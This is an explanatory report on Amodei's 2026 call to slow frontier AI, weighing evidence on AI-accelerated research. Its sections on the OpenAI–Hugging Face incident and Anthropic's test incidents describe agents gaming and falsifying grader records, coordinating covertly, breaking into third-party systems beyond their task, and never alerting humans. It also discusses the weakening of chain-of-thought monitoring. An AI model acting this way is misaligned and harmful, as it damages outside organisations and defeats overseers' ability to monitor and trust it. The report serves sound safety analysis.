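# Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI and Sam Altman's agreement

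## How the call came about

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the companies that build the most powerful AI models to improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds such models, wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported both replies and added that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, so the two are not purely competitors. Such agreement was still rare. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival firm, and by September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies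 were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it an unusual time to promise slower development. The Business Times, in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), found little precedent for a coordinated slowdown in such a competitive industry.

Amodei wanted outside safety assessors to work inside every leading AI company, with access close to an employee's. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek whatever agreement they could get with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan needs other people's consent. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive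 and resistance from President Donald Trump as obstacles.

### Basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As newer models improve, a frontier model in January may be ordinary by December. Companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier AI companies or labs.

Building a model takes several stages, and much of the later argument depends on which of them a slowdown would affect. The work begins with research, in which staff try out new designs, data and training methods, mostly on small models, where a failed experiment costs little. Pretraining follows, and is the first and largest stage of training. The company runs a vast amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm repeatedly changes them so that the model gets better at predicting what comes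 next in the data. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions, so the company trains it further. Some of this later training uses examples of good answers. A growing part uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a faulty program. An automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff then test the model and use it inside the company, sometimes well before anyone outside can. The company releases the model to customers last, and the public normally sees only this stage.

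Many recent models can work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line. A company can also run hundreds of agents together on one task, a group that Amodei and others call a swarm.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and also the study of how to do so. Misalignment is different from misuse. When a criminal has a model write malicious software, that is misuse, because the model did what its user wanted and the user is at fault. When a model breaks into a computer that nobody asked it to touch, that is misalignment, and the fault is in the model or in how people trained and released it. Amodei's essay covers both dangers, which call for different remedies.

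Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. During internal use, a new model writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers. This speeds up their research, so the next model arrives sooner and is even better at research. The process counts as "full" when no human takes part or understands the result. In September, Amodei made the more modest claim that this loop was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

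### June to August 2026

Amodei had made a milder proposal in June 2026. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the United States should test frontier models before release, much as it certifies aircraft. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It had backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

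Amodei had stopped there because he thought a law written before the risks were clear would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He wrote that Anthropic had had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. He now thought the risks were clear. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, by his account, could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

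The June proposal had these parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or deter deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks in those four areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
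- The tester could be a public agency, on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights against theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The June plan appears to restrict only the release of models. A company whose model failed the test could presumably keep using it internally to build the next one. So although the plan lists automated research among the things to test for, it would do little directly to slow the loop that worried Amodei in September. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." In the same essay, he urged democracies to keep their lead over China and other rivals. He compared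 a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and anyone who holds that view needs a good reason to slow down.

Two disclosures in July, made about a week apart, were among the reasons for the call. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during tests, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached real computer systems during tests. The Associated Press does not say which disclosure came first.

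 The two companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on methods and institutions for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

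*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement opened with 1,134 signatories. The list later grew to 1,171. Senior signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google; and Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

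The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, on the ground that society "may need the option to buy time". That made the statement easier to sign, since someone who thinks the present speed is fine can still want the ability to reduce it. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that people inside the labs took runaway progress seriously, but weak evidence that they wanted to go slower in July. Some went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. In August OpenAI said that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

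### The week of 7 September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US time, that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.) He added that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

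Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

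Coxon had worked at the two companies for a total of three years, but only four months at Anthropic. In an Axios interview that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, he said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account is useful evidence of the incentives inside the labs and of what his colleagues believe. He did not expose any particular wrongdoing, although the interview's headline calls him a whistleblower.

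The resignation became a larger story when Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead who was staying at Anthropic, replied the same evening. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The percentage is a personal judgement, given without a calculation. His remark about the missing plan carries more weight, because it describes work he helps to lead.

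Security specialists were less alarmed. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be a more achievable place to start. He conceded that alignment looked much harder than security.

On Thursday 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat-intelligence report on malicious uses of its Claude models that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group that mainly targeted Ukraine and Europe used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. Vicens and Baptista (2026), writing for Reuters in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research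 efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, also counted five examples of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

Most of this comes from Anthropic alone, although Microsoft had described some of the Russian group's methods in July. It is evidence of misuse, in the sense given above, and almost all of it involved models below Anthropic's most capable class. It supports the case for better safeguards on models customers already use, but it is little evidence of whether the next models are coming too fast.

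A day later Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, published a post giving his own reasons for leaving. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt that their companies were "trapped in a race" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Amodei's essay appeared the next morning.

It is unclear how much the week's uproar prompted the essay. Berkowitz thought it was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over "the last few months" because of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. His signature on the July statement fits that account. Coxon may have had more influence on his decision to publish that Saturday.

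AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter recorded in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. In December, the White House made an announcement on auditors, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
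|---|---|
| June | Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI says it will slow development of Astra |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation; Hubinger replies |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its threat-intelligence report |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman and Musk agree |
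| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House Accord |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* |
| 3 December | The White House says six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December |

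## Amodei's argument that AI is outrunning its safeguards

The two developments that changed Amodei's mind, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, do different jobs in his argument. The attack is his evidence that models can behave badly, and it leads him to fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Self-improvement is his reason for thinking there is little time left to fix the models. So the case for going slower, as opposed to merely being more careful, depends mostly on self-improvement. Put as numbered steps, it runs:

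1. AI models now speed up the research that produces better AI models.
2. Capabilities therefore improve faster than the work of understanding and controlling them.
3. Current models are capable enough, and go wrong in enough ways, to teach researchers how to align stronger ones.
4. Extra time is therefore worth buying now, although it was not in 2023.

Public numbers support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain. There is less evidence that safety work is falling behind, and most of it comes from people inside the labs. The claim that researchers can learn the necessary lessons from today's models can be partly checked. Amodei's claim that a year or two would make a large difference is his own judgement.

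### Faster coding

People who say that AI speeds up AI research may mean that staff write code faster, that they get more research done, or that the models improve faster. These claims are easy to confuse, and the gains look much larger in coding speed than in how fast the models improve.

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its own research, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

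In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Polls like this are weak evidence. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a different staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it showed little. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

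Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then becomes about 1.8 times faster. If the code wrote itself instantly, the gain would still be only twofold, because the other half of the work takes as long as it ever did. Anthropic has already met this problem: its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

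When code is easier to produce, people also choose to do different work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software error. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic counts it as work that would not otherwise have been done. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

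### Faster research

Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, in company figures dating back to January 2025. But when agents succeeded at a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once, and researchers handed over very little of their high-level planning to agents.

Models do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training.

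Deciding what to try next is a better test of a researcher. Anthropic's staff deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a colleague had chosen a poor next step, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's answer to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

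An outside test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It aims to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, separately from how well it writes code. The model being tested describes each experiment in words and cannot run anything. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and budget, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

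Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the frontier models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

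This is good evidence that models have become much more economical experimenters, and it covers a skill that coding statistics miss. It is not evidence that research at the labs now doubles in speed every three months:

- The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, shows no acceleration at all. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach a good result sooner, without ending up correspondingly further ahead.
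- Every task comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, although four tasks were too few to make the drop statistically significant. Real research problems rarely come with a clean score.
- The tasks run on one chip, and somebody has already chosen the problem. Frontier research uses vastly more computing power, and choosing the problem may be the most valuable part of it.

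Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the final submissions for originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not call for invention.

### Faster gains in capability

The best evidence of how fast the models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, nearly two months after Amodei's essay. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

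METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the pace since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4.

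A faster pace does not by itself prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with the labs' greater use of reinforcement learning. So new training methods can almost double the pace without AI doing much of the research. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the one in 2024.

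METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. However, METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, which is a guess by people who saw the internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

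Anthropic's earlier wording was more restrained than Amodei's "drastically faster". In a public report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, though the company allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. An eightfold rise in code has accompanied roughly a doubling in the pace of improvement, which is about what one would expect if coding had been a large part of the work but far from all of it.

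Amodei is worried about where the loop leads if nobody restrains it, since a doubling alone would hardly justify his alarm. Claims about where it leads rely more on forecasts than on evidence. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results made him strongly expect that the present speed could continue into recursive self-improvement. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Both men have seen data that the public has not, and outsiders cannot test either prediction today.

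Jaffe and Sherburn use an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index adds more than about 15% to effective research effort. Cunningham's team had estimated about 9%. If the TasteVal trend holds in real frontier research, it raises the total above the threshold for most plausible values, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it does not sustain itself at all. In this model, keeping people in the work slows progress, and the speed-up could become self-sustaining fairly abruptly if the labs stopped needing them.

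### Whether safety work is falling behind

Even if capabilities improve twice as fast as before, safety work need not fall behind, because the same models can do safety research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the experiment is still a case of AI speeding up alignment work.

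Amodei's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, that AI helps capability research more than safety research. A decent reason to believe this is Pachocki's observation that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. Much safety work depends on things that are hard to measure, since no automatic grader can measure whether a model will behave well in situations that appear unmonitored.

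The ability to judge ideas for safety research is also hard to measure. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses 92 comparisons to test whether models can tell which research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. A computer scores TasteVal, whereas the answers in *TASTE* are open to dispute, which probably makes this skill harder to train into a model.

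Pachocki also describes a safeguard that is getting weaker. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company avoids training on this text so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The method is becoming less reliable partly because the reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. This is one company's account, but it is specific, and a lab has little to gain commercially by admitting it.

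Pachocki, however, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety is therefore improving too, and the dispute is over whether capabilities are improving faster. Alignment has no accepted index comparable to the one for capabilities, so the claim that AI is outrunning its safeguards depends on the judgement of people who work on both.

### Why now and not in 2023

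When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also objected that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 wanted extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He now argues that the models are a "gold mine" of lessons about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

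The history of the field gives him some support. Pachocki writes that concrete advances in alignment have usually been closely linked to advances in capability. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, became useful only with reasoning models, and OpenAI saw its first convincing results with those models in mid-2023. A lab that had stopped advancing capabilities at the start of that year would have had no reasoning models to try the method on.

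But if researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, they will presumably learn even more from those of 2028. In any year, somebody could call the current models bacteria and recommend waiting for the next ones, so the argument can't be used to decide when to slow down.

The best reply is that Amodei's test was whether present models show the failures that people need to study, even though researchers would always learn more from stronger ones. In 2023 models mostly did not show those failures. Now they cheat on tests and attack computers that nobody asked them to touch. Researchers therefore have a backlog of real failures to work through, and each new generation adds danger as well as knowledge. Slowing down makes sense when the backlog is long and the next step is risky. Pacing would only delay stronger models, so researchers could still learn from them later.

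That answers the charge that the reasoning never recommends slowing. It does not establish when slowing became warranted, and a critic could fairly say that this happened before September 2026. It also leaves out one of Amodei's own reasons for wanting time, that society needs longer to debate how people should use the technology. That reason does not depend on how much can be learned from the models, and it applied in 2023 as well.

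### What a year or two would buy

Amodei believes that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used them to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He names four uses for the time, which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists:

- Operational excellence: better monitoring, better sandboxes (sealed-off systems in which a model can act without reaching anything real), and the removal of faults from training data and training environments.
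- Alignment: better ways of training it into models.
- Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model, a little as a brain scan does for a person.
- Testing and evaluation: a wider range of tests, because more capable models are better at looking aligned while they hide problems.

Extra time would help more with some of these problems than with others. Fixing a leaky sandbox or a badly designed training exercise is engineering, and a competent team with six more months will very likely fix more of them. Alignment and interpretability are research, and nobody can promise a result by a given date. The promise of a "greatly" reduced risk is therefore easiest to believe for accidents caused by haste, and much harder to assess for models that deliberately deceive the people testing them.

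Amodei's September 2026 figure of one to two years looks like a rule of thumb, since he had used the same one seventeen months and several generations of models earlier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he hoped that restrictions on selling AI chips to China would give interpretability an extra one to two years to mature before transformative AI arrived.

Some critics think the proposed slowdown is far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He and his colleagues do not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace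 the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the proposal to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop.

In Amodei's defence, he was comparing an extra year or two with no extra time, and did not promise that it would solve alignment for superintelligence. A delay can be well worth having even if it is too short to do that. It would let the labs fix known faults before the next few generations of models arrive. It would also show how quickly alignment research moves when people give it priority, which they would need to know before deciding whether to slow down further.

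This defence works better for the September essay than for what followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, particularly since Evan Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for building superintelligence safely. An extra year or two could remove much of the danger if alignment is mostly careful engineering, but if it needs a scientific idea that nobody has had yet, that time might produce safer agents and little progress on the larger problem.

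## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The incident is Amodei's best evidence that today's models need fixing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it set the dates under study and could remove non-public information.

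### What the agents had to do

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

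Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the intended flaw cannot be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service that supplied the agents with software. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched found this message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

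They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, but the agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected and went to Hugging Face for clues about it. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents had also exploited previously unknown flaws and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

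### How it ended

Hugging Face, which reconstructed some 17,600 of the agents' actions, says they spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The company shut them out on 13 July, but the attack was already fading because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was.

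OpenAI took longer to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained control of one of its own research clusters. A day later its staff found that some credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI stopped the test and disclosed its part on 21 July.

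OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found agents using a message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. The company has since found that the monitoring system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Better supervision might therefore have prevented the attack even with the same badly behaved models.

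The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. They also took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and stored files in somebody's account at another company. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages, Paubox reported. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he is alarmed by how the agents behaved.

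### Whether the agents were "fanatically devoted"

Amodei writes that the swarm essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". He cites the choice of targets, the agents' self-sacrifice and their attempt to hack the grader as evidence.

He is right about the grader. The agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions, and interfere with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though the entries METR found were small and obvious tests. By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the grader.

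He is also right that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised this. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." But Amodei goes too far when he calls the targets "unrelated to the task at hand". Hugging Face hosted data from a closely related test. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The models classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access for the group, but most of the recruits still had a reason connected with the test and were willing to break into another company to cheat on it.

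To get information for the others, some agents did run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, but they often thought they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by cheating, so they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One with a very large budget remaining hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented one of the risky experiments, removed its own version minutes before submitting because the danger to its score was too great.

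"Collective" is a fair description of this behavior, and "devoted" is defensible. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, and METR noticed no agents living off the others' work. "Fanatically" is harder to justify. Only 21 of the 100 recruits showed a wish to help their peers or strengthen the group. OpenAI found agents that refused to join because the attack was unethical, and others that ignored requests and got in one another's way. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

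No agent alerted a human, a more worrying finding that Amodei does not stress. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting anyone.

These counts are rough because the investigators had too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI had trained its models to work in groups on some tasks, and it believes this habit spread to tasks where it had forbidden communication, which would explain the teamwork.

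### Anthropic's own incidents

Amodei argues that every frontier AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic's own tests had given it reason to think so. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth turned up in August. In every case, Anthropic had told Claude to find a flag in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the simulation connected to the internet.

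| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and took user data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
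| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found the case months later |

These cases were milder in the respects that matter most to Amodei's argument. In each, a single Claude agent kept to its assigned task and did not have to break out of a sandbox, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. The difference was smaller for the victims. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

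Anthropic's first explanation was also too kind to its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had thought it was in a simulation. In September it instead blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Its researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

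The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the OpenAI agents, because METR inferred their devotion largely from their written reasoning.

Amodei's claim that such incidents have happened across the industry has support beyond these two companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of others at the major AI companies.

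### The botnet forecast

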